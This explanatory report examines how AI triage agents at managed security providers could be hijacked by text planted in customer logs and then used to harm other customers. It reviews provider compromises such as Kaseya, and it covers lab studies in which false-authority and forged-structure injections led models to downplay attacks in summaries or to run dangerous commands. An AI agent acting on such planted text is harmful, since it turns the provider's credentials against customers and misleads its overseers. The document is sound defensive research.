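# Cross-customer damage from hijacked AI agents at managed security providers

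## What does a managed security provider's AI agent do, and what access does it hold?

A managed security service provider is a firm that monitors and defends the computer systems of many other organisations. Companies hire one because attacks can happen at night and few companies can staff their own round-the-clock monitoring. These firms now give a growing part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading data and calling other programs until they finish a task. An agent reads records from one customer's systems, including some that attackers can write, and the login it uses may reach the systems of many customers.

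An attacker inside one customer's systems might therefore steer the agent into harming the other customers. No publicly known incident up to October 2026 has involved this full sequence. Attackers have broken into providers and then into their customers, and researchers have steered agents with planted text in tests. The claim that an attacker could combine the two is an inference from how providers build their systems.

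### Providers and their tools

Many small firms leave all their computing to a managed service provider (MSP), a general IT contractor that sets up laptops, installs updates and runs the mail system. It works largely through a remote management tool, which lets its staff install programs and run commands on customers' machines from one console. Attackers abused such a tool in the 2021 Kaseya attack. A managed security service provider (MSSP, or here simply "provider") has a narrower job, watching for intrusions. In managed detection and response (MDR), the provider also acts on what it finds, which requires more access. ITWeb's *Smarter, faster and autonomous* describes traditional MDR as security software plus human experts, with fixed rules that look for known signs of attack.

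*Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) describes a security firm that reaches its customers through general IT companies, each with its own clients. A dental practice may therefore be two contracts away from the firm whose agent can lock its staff out of their email.

A provider gets its data from two kinds of software. The first, endpoint detection and response (EDR), is a program on each laptop and server that records which processes start, which files they touch and which connections they open. Analysts can also use it to cut a machine off from the network, stop a process or, in many products, run commands remotely. The second is a central log system (security information and event management, or SIEM), which collects records from mail accounts, firewalls, web servers and usually the EDR. It applies rules to these records and raises an alert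 when an event matches a suspicious pattern. Telemetry means all the logs, alerts and file records that a customer's systems send to the provider. A response action is any step that changes the customer's systems, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or running a script.

The rules flag a lot of harmless activity, so providers want help reviewing the alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with analysts that put false alarms near 99% of all alerts, and industry surveys that put them at 40–45%. Even at the lower rate, people have to read many false alarms.

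### How one login reaches many customers

Inside a shared EDR or log system, each customer has a separate account with its own data, called a tenant. Signing in to 200 tenants one at a time would be slow, so vendors offer an account that sits above the others. CrowdStrike's *Endpoint Security* (2024) describes one such feature, Flight Control, in which the provider holds a parent account and each customer a child account. Someone signed in to the parent can see every customer's alerts in one list, filter the list to a single child, and search the events of all the children at once. Policies written in the parent are available in every child, while a policy written in a child stays there. An edit to a shared policy would presumably reach every customer that uses it.

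Flight Control also lets a provider narrow this reach. The provider sorts the child tenants into groups, sorts its staff into user groups, and assigns roles that link user groups to tenant groups. A junior team might then only view events for customers in one region, while a senior team can also respond to them. A credential's entitlement is the set of tenants it may reach. A parent credential is a login or key whose entitlement covers many or all of a provider's tenants. The number of parent credentials at a provider depends on how carefully it has set up the groups.

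Delegated administration gives the provider much the same access through the customer's consent. *How Granular Delegated Admin Privileges (GDAP) allows Sentinel customers to delegate access* (Basha, 2026) explains Microsoft's scheme for Defender, its family of detection products, and Sentinel, its SIEM. The customer opens the relationship, the provider requests the permissions it wants, and the customer gives or refuses final approval. For Sentinel, the provider's staff groups must also receive permissions on the customer's log store. According to Basha, the extension to security providers that do not also resell Microsoft's cloud entered public preview on 16 April 2026. Providers can also use guest accounts to access Defender data, but Microsoft requires another service, Azure Lighthouse, for queries across several customers' Sentinel data.

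Each customer sees and approves the access it grants the provider, but does not approve each action taken with that access. If 200 customers approve the same staff group, any person or software in that group can reach all 200 tenants. No customer agreed to that combined access, and none can see it from its own tenant.

### One alert, step by step

An alert reaches an agent as a structured record. Wei and colleagues built CORTEX, a research system of several cooperating agents, on investigations from working security operations centres (SOCs, the teams that handle alerts). Each record in their data includes the tenant, the time, a risk score, and fields such as the user name, machine name, file name and full command line.

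The agent then gathers evidence through tool calls, in which the model writes out the name of a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. CORTEX has tools to fetch a user's record, search raw logs, run a structured query and update the status of the case. It finds and calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each MCP server must also determine which tenant a request is for.

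Tool results are added as text to the model's context, and the model decides whether to request more. CORTEX made an average of 3.1 tool calls per alert and took a median of 152 seconds. A single agent with the same tools took 45 seconds but raised more false alarms (24.9% against 14.2%). Wei and colleagues gave each alert a fresh memory so that information from one case could not carry over to the next.

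The agent then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it for deeper investigation, a step first-line analysts call triage. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so wrongly closing one does far more harm than wrongly escalating one. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents triage. They replayed four days of recorded company logs through a live SIEM and gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, apparently because they took the empty result as evidence that the activity was harmless. The researchers' own design, in which separate agents challenge and then judge each proposed verdict,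 missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people. The sample is narrow, since nearly all the attack alerts came from the early scouting of a web server, but the agents failed even without an attacker trying to deceive them.

Finally, a person or an automated system may take a response action. Commercial providers arrange these steps differently. Huntress' *AI Signal Triage* describes an agent that first looks for other open alerts on the same machine or account and groups them into one case. Anything that resembles a live intruder goes straight to the top of the queue for human review. For the remaining cases, the agents collect evidence, such as what ran on the machine before and after the alert, or how a suspicious sign-in compares with the habits of the rest of the organisation.

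### Planted text and borrowed authority

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the evidence it examines as text. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in data that the model will read, which the model then follows. Intruders can plant such instructions in telemetry through the names of the files they drop and the commands they run. Sometimes an attacker can do this without breaking in, because a web server typically logs the address each visitor requests, even when the request fails. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests. Manipulated telemetry is telemetry containing text or events that an attacker placed there to influence whoever reads it. Wei and colleagues list prompt injection among the limitations of CORTEX.

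If the injection works, the agent is hijacked, meaning it follows the attacker's instructions with its owner's permissions. Computer security has long called the underlying fault a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. When a user named the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to it, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

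UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of course slides, traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write in the user's own directory because of who was running it, and in the billing file because the system trusted it with the accounts. Nothing in the request marked which authority it was using. A confused deputy is thus a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority, which they lack. A provider's agent is in a similar position if it acts on a line in one customer's log using the provider's credential. The access check passes because the credential is the provider's. The blast radius is the set of customers and systems that one such compromise can damage, and the agent's entitlement roughly limits the part it can damage directly.

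### What vendors let their agents do alone

The harm a hijacked agent could do also depends on which actions it can take before a person reviews them. Almost all public information on this comes from vendors, who compete on speed, so the figures that follow are their claims about their own products.

Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced on 8 July that its agent contains hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in as little as 21 seconds. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, published the same day, says that in that time the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends active sessions and logs its reasoning. The agent sends cases below a confidence threshold to a human analyst and acts on the rest without prior approval. Human control over those actions consists of the limits that analysts set in advance, the log, and an analyst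 available by phone afterwards.

The company told Fairfield that for months it let the agent only recommend actions, while analysts checked each recommendation against what they would have done. The release describes training material from hundreds of breaches and nearly a million accounts, while the post of the same day describes thousands of breaches and millions of accounts. The agent does not yet act alone on laptops and servers; Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* lists autonomous containment there as still in validation. Blackpoint also does not say how much of the decision a language model makes and how much other machine learning makes. That affects the risk, since planted instructions work on a model that reads language but not on one that only scores sign-in patterns.

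Pondurance, another MDR firm, gives its AI similar authority. Its release, reprinted as TechIntelPro's *Pondurance Launches MDR Essentials with Autonomous Kanati AI SOC* (2026), advertises a "fully-autonomous" service that can end a user's sessions, revoke the tokens that keep applications signed in, and suspend an account until an analyst has reviewed it.

Other vendors require human approval for higher-impact actions. Arctic Wolf, which has more than 10,000 customer organisations, has a response agent that both recommends and executes actions. Arctic Wolf's *Aurora Agentic SOC* requires human approval for anything irreversible, high-impact or low-confidence, and for escalations to the customer. In eSentire's *Controlled Autonomy SecOps*, the customer defines what the agent may do, and the agent passes anything outside those limits to a person. Agents prepare high-consequence actions, and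 an analyst confirms them. eSentire promises that every automated action is reversible, which would help with a disabled account but would not undo the downtime a business had already suffered.

According to Huntress' *What Our AI SOC Analyst Can Do*, its AI agent, Athena, may declare an incident malicious and send the customer a report with repair advice without human involvement, but it may not change its own playbooks. The document is inconsistent about closing alerts as harmless. In the summary, a human reviews every such closure, while the longer explanation requires review only when the findings are inconclusive. Huntress also doesn't specify whether Athena isolates machines by itself.

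Sophos is the most cautious of the group. Hovor's *Sophos AI Agents* describes one agent that sorts new detections and another that investigates by running queries and calling other systems. Human analysts then confirm the findings and take the action, but an agent still decides which detections an analyst needs to see.

Speed alone is a poor guide to what an agent is doing. CrowdStrike's *Agentic MDR that stops breaches* gives a median of one minute to contain a threat, while CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its agents took 8.5 minutes on average to investigate a case in internal tests. The release compares this average with the longest human investigation, 48 minutes, which makes the agents look better. Because the average investigation takes much longer than the median containment, fixed, pre-written playbooks probably do much of the fast containment. Text planted by an attacker cannot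 change what a fixed playbook does, although a faked event can still trigger one.

Buyers remain wary of letting AI act on its own. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, 14% of security professionals said they let AI act without human approval, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until they could better understand its decisions. Most of these providers have taken a middle course, in which people set the limits and review the risky decisions but don't approve each automated step. ITPro's *The human-on-the-loop advantage for MSSPs* calls this "human-on-the-loop."

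Vendors' published limits concern the type of action and the model's confidence. Vendors do not state in the same documents which tenants the agent's credential can reach while it works on one customer's case.

### A provider of 200 customers

A hypothetical provider with 200 customers, each with 150 machines, makes the possible damage easier to work out. With 30,000 machines in total, it is small compared with the firms above. eSentire claims more than 2,000 organisations and 2 million endpoints, and Huntress' *Meet Athena* reports over 270,000 business customers.

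The provider runs EDR through a parent account and keeps its customers' logs in one SIEM. Its agent can search logs, isolate machines and disable accounts without human approval, and it signs in with a parent credential that covers all 200 tenants. These assumptions are on the permissive side. Several of the vendors above require a person to approve the more drastic steps, and a careful provider would give the agent a narrower credential.

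The provider receives an alert that a server at customer A has run an unfamiliar command. An intruder controls that server and chose the wording of the command and the names of the files around it. The agent opens the case and begins to search customer A's logs. The provider is the intruder's only connection to the other 199 customers, which have 29,850 machines in total.

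## What did the Kaseya attack and other provider compromises do to customers?

Attackers have already used providers' tools to reach the providers' customers. In the cases below, they got into those tools through software flaws, phishing or stolen keys, not by hijacking a provider's AI agent. Most of the firms whose tools they abused were MSPs, which are general IT contractors, rather than security providers. The cases still show what happens when an outsider takes over software that controls many customers' machines.

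### The attack of 2 July 2021

Kaseya is a Florida software company that sells a remote management tool called VSA, mainly to MSPs. The MSP installs a client program on every machine it looks after and controls them all from one VSA server. (Kaseya calls this program an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) Some Kaseya customers rented space on servers that Kaseya ran (the hosted version). Others ran their own VSA servers, some of which accepted connections from the open internet.

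Kaseya's direct customers are the firms that bought VSA from it. Some of those firms are MSPs, and their clients are the downstream businesses.

The attackers were affiliates of REvil, a Russian-speaking criminal group that let others use its ransomware for a share of the proceeds. They got in through a flaw catalogued as CVE-2021-30116. Rapid7 (2021), a security company that kept a daily log of the attack, lists it as a credentials leak combined with a logic error, with the maximum severity score of 10. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which reports flaws privately to software makers, had told Kaseya about this flaw and six others. Kaseya had fixed four of the seven by 8 May. According to Cisco Talos (2021), the institute was still in the disclosure process for CVE-2021-30116 when the attack came.

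The flaw let the attackers skip the login and run commands on a VSA server. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reproduces the traces left in one server's web log, which are six consecutive requests. The attackers then used VSA's ordinary functions to send ransomware to the managed machines, and Kaseya found no sign that they had altered VSA's code. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by ZDNET, said the ransomware was disguised as an update named "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix". It also went to the MSPs' clients, so businesses that had never bought anything from Kaseya lost access to their files.

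According to Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021), the attack then ran as follows on each Windows machine:

1. The VSA client wrote an encoded file to its working folder. Kaseya required customers to exempt that folder from antivirus scans.
2. The client ran a chain of commands that began with a long pause, about an hour and a half in the example that Sophos took apart.
3. The next command tried to switch off much of Microsoft Defender, the protection built into Windows. Its targets included real-time scanning, ransomware protection and the reporting of suspicious files to Microsoft.
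4. A renamed copy of a Windows utility decoded the file, and the client started the resulting program with system-level privileges.
5. That program unpacked an old but genuine copy of Microsoft's antivirus software next to a malicious library. The antivirus software loaded the library, which then encrypted the local disk and any connected drives from inside a program that carried Microsoft's signature.

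Cisco Talos first saw a command from the attack at 10:31 a.m. US Eastern time and first saw the ransomware's installer run at 12:26 p.m. The script compared the machine's clock with 12:30, which would fit a plan to start the encryption everywhere at about the same time, although Sophos thought the length of the pause was random. Either way, the attack was on some machines for up to two hours before any damage was visible.

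Most victims faced a demand for $45,000, which would double after a week. REvil also offered one decryption tool for all victims for $70 million. The demands varied with the size of the victim, and Sophos concluded that the attackers had used the VSA servers to tell small MSP clients from larger organisations. The attackers apparently did not try to steal data, which Sophos attributed to the scale of the operation. Blechová's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)* reports that the Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close more than half its stores in Sweden, and that the attack also hit 11 schools in New Zealand.

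### Shutdown and recovery

Kaseya learned of a possible problem around midday. It shut down its hosted servers and told customers by email, phone and in-product notice to switch off any servers they ran themselves. Gately (2021), in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*, reports that the company closed access within an hour. Its first public notice came at about 4 pm, three and a half hours after the encryption began. Speed mattered to the MSPs because the attackers shut administrators out of VSA early in the attack.

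Switching a server off stopped it from sending new commands but could not cancel those that machines had already received. It was still worth doing, since the one new compromise Kaseya heard of on 3 July was at a customer that had left its server on.

Kaseya found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any hosted customer, but its published accounts do not give a technical reason why they escaped. Its running log, *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021), described hosted customers on the first evening as "never at-risk" while also promising to restore service once Kaseya had confirmed this. All the known break-ins were on servers that customers ran themselves. Kaseya could shut down its own servers in one step, whereas customers running their own had to receive the warning and act on it. It is unclear from the log whether the flaw was still open on the hosted servers that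 day. The hosted customers' escape does not show that hosting is safer, since an intruder who got into a hosted server might have reached several MSPs' clients at once.

Kaseya's precautionary shutdown of its hosted servers left hosted customers whom the attackers never touched without the tool for more than nine days. Kaseya first expected to reopen the servers within 24 hours, but a fault blocked a restart on 6 July. The last servers came back early on 12 July, a few hours after Kaseya released the patch for customer-run servers. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised businesses whose remote tool was down to install security updates by hand. Criminals also began sending fake Kaseya emails, and the company stopped putting links in its own.

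Victims without backups waited longer. The ransomware overwrote the original files with encrypted data, so data-recovery tools could not restore them. On 21 July, 19 days after the attack, Kaseya obtained a universal decryption tool from a third party that it did not name. It denied paying for the tool, directly or through anyone else. REvil later claimed that one of its programmers had generated the universal key by mistake and handed it out with a batch of ordinary ones.

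### How many businesses did it reach?

The published numbers differ a lot, partly because they count different things. Kaseya reported fewer than 40 compromised direct customers on the first evening and fewer than 60 by 5 July. Gately gives about 50, including 35 MSPs. Kaseya reported fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses in its log, and its chief executive, Fred Voccola, gave a range of 800 to 1,500. Sophos independently counted more than 70 MSPs and more than 350 further organisations, according to a statement reprinted by The Cyber Post, and expected the true total to be higher than any single security company could see.

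Dividing one count by the other gives a multiplier, the number of downstream businesses that each compromised direct customer exposed.

| Basis | Direct customers | Downstream businesses | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya's upper bound for direct customers | 60 | 800–1,500 | 13–25 |
| Gately, all direct customers | 50 | 800–1,500 | 16–30 |
| Gately, MSPs only | 35 | 800–1,500 | 23–43 |
| Sophos' own count, from The Cyber Post | 70 | 350 | 5 |

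The usual estimate of the multiplier, 13 to 25 in the first row, is rough. Kaseya gave upper limits, which some accounts reported as minimums. Cisco Talos, for instance, wrote of "at least 60" customers where Kaseya had written "fewer than 60". The direct customers that were not MSPs probably had no downstream businesses, which pulls the average down. Sophos' figure of 70 MSPs exceeds Kaseya's total for all direct customers, so the two companies must have counted differently or one of them was wrong.

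Kaseya's downstream figure is also unclear. Voccola described it as the number of small businesses managed by the penetrated MSPs "or that were directly impacted", which could mean the MSPs' whole client lists rather than the clients that lost files. Kaseya's ordinary business also suggests this. The company had more than 36,000 customers, which together managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses, or about 22 to 28 each. The attack's figure of 13 to 25 businesses per penetrated MSP is close to that average. Either the attack reached most of the clients of each MSP it entered, or Kaseya estimated the damage by adding up client lists. In both cases, the figure is a better estimate of how many businesses were exposed than of how many machines the ransomware encrypted.

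REvil's claim of more than a million infected devices is hard to believe. It would mean an average of about 670 machines at each of 1,500 businesses. Security Affairs quotes Kaseya's description of the typical client as a business with fewer than 30 employees, such as a dentist's office or a local restaurant. At one machine per employee, 1,500 such businesses would have fewer than 45,000 machines. A few big victims such as Coop would raise that total, but probably not twentyfold. REvil also had a reason to exaggerate, because it was demanding a $70 million ransom.

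The Kaseya attack harmed under 0.2% of the small businesses that Kaseya's customers managed, because the attackers entered few VSA servers.

### Other attacks through remote management tools

REvil had attacked MSPs' customers before Kaseya. Sophos mentions a 2019 ransomware outbreak, later attributed to the group, that hit more than 20 small local governments in Texas. That is roughly as many victims as one MSP's client list would account for in the Kaseya attack.

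On 19 February 2024 ConnectWise disclosed two flaws in older versions of ScreenConnect, its tool for controlling computers remotely. According to Sophos (2024), one of them let an intruder bypass the login and received the maximum severity score. Version 23.9.8 fixed both. Huntress' *SlashAndGrab* reports that, before victims updated, intruders used ScreenConnect to install other ways in, including a second remote management tool and a hidden remote-login program. Updating ScreenConnect afterwards would have fixed the original flaws but left the intruders with access. Huntress also saw one account name, "oldadmin", running similar commands at several victim organisations. That suggests one group was working through a list of victims, though it does not establish that the victims shared an MSP.

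Attackers can compromise a provider by phishing its staff, without exploiting a software flaw. In late January 2025, an administrator at an MSP received an email that looked like a ScreenConnect login alert. Sophos' *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream* attributes the email, with high confidence, to an affiliate of the Qilin ransomware group. The attackers obtained the administrator's credentials and then launched ransomware attacks on the MSP's customers.

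The 2025 attack through SimpleHelp, a competing remote tool, is more like the Kaseya attack. Sophos assessed with medium confidence that the attackers entered an MSP's SimpleHelp server through a chain of flaws made public that January (*DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*). They stole data, used the tool to spread DragonForce ransomware, and threatened to publish what they had taken. Sophos noticed the attack because the MSP's legitimate SimpleHelp server pushed out a suspicious installer, according to The Hacker News' *MSP SimpleHelp Flaws to Deploy Ransomware* (2025). Sophos' EDR blocked the encryption on one customer's network. The number of other customers harmed is not publicly known, because Sophos disclosed neither the MSP's name nor the number of victims (Techzine, *DragonForce attacks MSP and spreads ransomware to customers*).

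### October 2026: one key for many tenants

In the largest case of 2026 so far, attackers stole a ConnectWise credential and sent no remote commands to laptops or servers. The credential was for Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, a service ConnectWise sold that copied customers' email, files and chats out of Microsoft 365. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that an administrator at each customer approved broad permissions for the backup application, which could then read and write data without any person signing in. The stolen credential worked in every tenant that had given approval.

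On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone signed in as the backup application to one customer after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order. Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants. It later found sign-in attempts at nearly 1,000, more than 300 of which had succeeded. Microsoft, which can see more of its own cloud, counted attempts against more than 2,250 tenants, at up to 2,900 a minute. Microsoft said most of the attempts failed, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026).

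The attackers used AI in this attack, which differs from an outsider steering a provider's own agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports Microsoft's assessment that Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, used an AI framework called ARTEX to scan for targets, guess passwords and abuse application permissions. The group often gained privileged access to an organisation in under three hours.

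A successful sign-in let the attackers read a customer's mail and files. They went further in some tenants, including two that ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* describes, citing Huntress. In both, the attackers made the stolen application a global administrator, the most powerful role in the tenant, and used it to add new secret keys to other applications, including Huntress' own security application. The keys would have worked until 2028, long after ConnectWise had cancelled the original credential. Huntress found and removed the key on its own application.

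The only clear barrier was that customers had to have approved the application. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) describes a separate wave against 16 tenants in fields such as national security and trade. It failed because most of them did not use ConnectWise, so the application had no identity in those tenants to sign in with.

ConnectWise switched off access to Cloud Backup at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, nearly two days after the sweep began, and to two related services about eight hours later. The shutdown left customers unable to restore data from their backups. ConnectWise began restoring access in phases on 22 October. It could not see into its customers' tenants, so MSPs had to work out for themselves whether the attackers had got in. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes an MSP in New York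 State whose staff needed several hours to establish that neither it nor its customers had been affected.

### November 2026: a forgotten add-on

*Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports another ScreenConnect attack less than a month later. On 11 November, an intruder pushed commands from several ScreenConnect control panels to groups of customers' machines. Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, a third-party add-on that lets other programs operate ScreenConnect. RMM+ relied on one shared key instead of ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and multifactor login. In two versions, that key was blank by default and the check accepted a blank answer. Most of the installations Huntress reviewed were legitimate ones left over from old projects.

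The commands installed copies of ScreenConnect that the attackers controlled and stopped the genuine one. They reached at least 288 computers at 48 organisations, about a third of them within ten minutes and all within about 90. ConnectWise disabled RMM+ and four similar add-ons in about 400 customer environments, many of which had probably not been attacked. It could do this centrally for the panels it hosted, but customers who ran their own had to disable the add-ons themselves. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* (2026), a post by a competitor, reports a second wave on 13 November that affected 205 computers at 41 organisations. On 16 November attacks were still under way against customer-run servers where the add-ons were still enabled and ScreenConnect had not been updated. The first wave used cloud-hosted panels, so hosting did not keep attackers out this time, but it again made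 the shutdown faster.

The attackers' toolkit also included code meant to spread in the opposite direction, starting from a customer. The code would wait on an infected customer machine for one of the provider's human technicians to connect, steal the technician's session and use it to reach other customers. The intruder at customer A would need to take the same path. The code failed in every log that Huntress had checked by 12 November.

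### What the cases have in common

In every case where the attack route is known, the harmful instruction or sign-in came through a product that the customer had chosen to give access. Customers had exempted Kaseya's folder from scanning and approved the backup application's permissions. As with delegated administration, one approval covered everything the product did afterwards.

Customers' systems checked where a command came from but not whether it made sense for that customer. A machine managed through VSA ran whatever its VSA server sent, and a Microsoft 365 tenant accepted anyone who held the backup application's credential. After the Kaseya attack, CISA advised MSPs to keep customers' data separate and not to share access between client networks. This would help against a stolen staff password with limited rights, but less against the Kaseya flaw or RMM+, because both let the attacker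 bypass the accounts and roles that usually set such limits.

Defenders also had very little time. The add-on attack reached about 96 machines in ten minutes, and the October sweep was over in two hours and 21 minutes. The Kaseya attack included a two-hour delay, but the attackers had hidden their work during it. In the larger cases, vendors limited the attacks mainly by closing the channel for everyone, including customers who had not been attacked. But changes already made inside customers' systems stayed in place. ConnectWise warned its customers in October that cutting the connection "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant".

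The protection that worked earlier than that ran on the customer's side and did not depend on the compromised tool. Sophos' EDR stopped DragonForce on one network. Sophos also says its products detected the REvil ransomware in 2021 despite the exempted folder, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. Customer-side protection is weaker at the provider with 200 customers, because the EDR is one of the tools its agent controls.

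## Can text planted in logs take control of a security agent?

In several tests, researchers planted text in logs and got language models to call attacks harmless or to run commands chosen by an attacker. Success rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, its task and the wording of the planted text. Almost all the evidence comes from laboratories, and none of the tests below used a security provider's own agent.

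### How an attacker gets to write in a log

A web server typically records the address a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives for itself. The visitor's software supplies both, so an attacker can put any text in them. An attacker can also choose the username in a failed login, the name in a domain lookup and the contents of a submitted form. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no password and no access to the company's network, and can only send traffic to its public servers. Such an attacker can still put text in front of a model that reads the company's logs.

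Most research on indirect prompt injection has used web pages and documents, where the attacker has to wait for someone to fetch the planted text. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a defender's logging system collects it automatically, with no extra effort from the attacker. Security logs also exist to record hostile activity, so nobody can assume that their contents are safe. A single request can carry both a break-in attempt and text meant to make that attempt look harmless.

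A provider can't simply drop these fields, because many attacks on web servers consist of a single odd request, such as one that puts database commands into a form (SQL injection). The attacker's text is then the main evidence.

Planted text can corrupt a security agent's verdict, so that the agent labels an attack harmless, leaves it out of a summary or advises people to do nothing. This works even on a model that only produces text, and it mostly helps an intruder stay hidden at the customer where the text appeared. Planted text can also make an agent with tools and permissions carry out a tool call that the attacker wants, which is the more direct threat to a provider's other customers.

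### Changing the verdict

Pandey and Bhujang tested the verdicts of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs, modelled on two public research datasets, and asked the model, which had no tools, to do three jobs that security teams give to AI assistants: label a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarise it, and recommend a response.

They added one of four kinds of planted text to each malicious entry:

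- a direct override, which tells the model to disregard its instructions;
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from an administrator who has already cleared the entry;
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by an official conclusion;
- an instruction dressed up to look like encoded data.

The study also tested the model in four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases or a rule that limited the model's output to a few fixed answers. Four kinds of text, four set-ups and three jobs make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

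Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, and the fake encoding failed at every job. The other two kinds succeeded much more often, and the table gives their success rates as a percentage of the malicious entries.

| Planted text | Job | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Labelling | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
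| False authority | Summarising | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| False authority | Recommending | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Forged structure | Labelling | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Forged structure | Summarising | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Forged structure | Recommending | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Summaries were the weakest point. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of them. In those cases the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no one needed to act, but it never explicitly called the entry harmless. For example, it summarised an entry containing an obvious SQL injection as "routine application traffic". A provider that monitored its agent only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

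Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three jobs, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with tags and fixed answers. This average makes the model and the defences look stronger than they were, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked. An attacker who used only false authority and forged structure would have succeeded about 50% of the time with no defence and about 24% with the best defence. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the filter and the fixed answers together, a combination that might have lowered the rate further.

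Adding another defence did not always help. False claims of authority fooled the labelling model 33% of the time with tags and a fixed list of answers, compared with 15% with tags alone, a gap larger than the margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Restricting the model's answers does not stop it from reading the false claim. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has to choose from a short list, its deference to the supposed administrator changes more of its decisions.

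The paper did not separately test the model on malicious logs without planted text, which would have shown whether the model was just bad at spotting attacks. The entries with the fake encoding happen to provide this check. They contained the same sorts of attack plus a string that had no effect, and the model never classified one as harmless or downplayed it. The planted text therefore explains the failures in the table. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, however, missed at least 40% of attack alerts without anyone trying to fool them, so real agents may both miss ordinary attacks and be misled by planted text.

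Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier published findings, which predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries, but the actual figure was zero. A newer model might resist false authority in the same way, or be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### Getting the agent to act

An attacker has more to gain from hijacking an agent that can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems by reading logs, working out what went wrong and running commands to fix it. Their job differs from a security agent's, but both work in a loop of reading records and then calling tools.

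Shah wrote 32 pieces of planted text and placed them among realistic entries in five kinds of cloud log. Six were meant to make the agent run the attacker's code on the machine, and the rest were meant to make it raise someone's permissions, copy out data or change settings. Ten more logs contained ordinary errors and no attack. Each agent could read the logs and issue any command, but the test software intercepted every command before it ran. Shah tested eight models five times on each log, for 160 attack trials per model.

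The table shows the results when the agent had instructions to "investigate and fix issues". The middle column also counts dangerous commands that differ from the planted one.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
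| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's exact command in its 160 trials, the best figure in the first column, and it flagged the planted text as suspicious in 115 of them. But in 31 trials it ran some other dangerous command, which Shah attributes to the planted text influencing the model's own investigation. The model did nothing dangerous on harmless logs, which supports that reading. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so apart from the trials where it ran the attacker's command word for word, the planted text may have made little difference.

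A model can detect an attack and still carry out part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified an instruction as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received the stolen data, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

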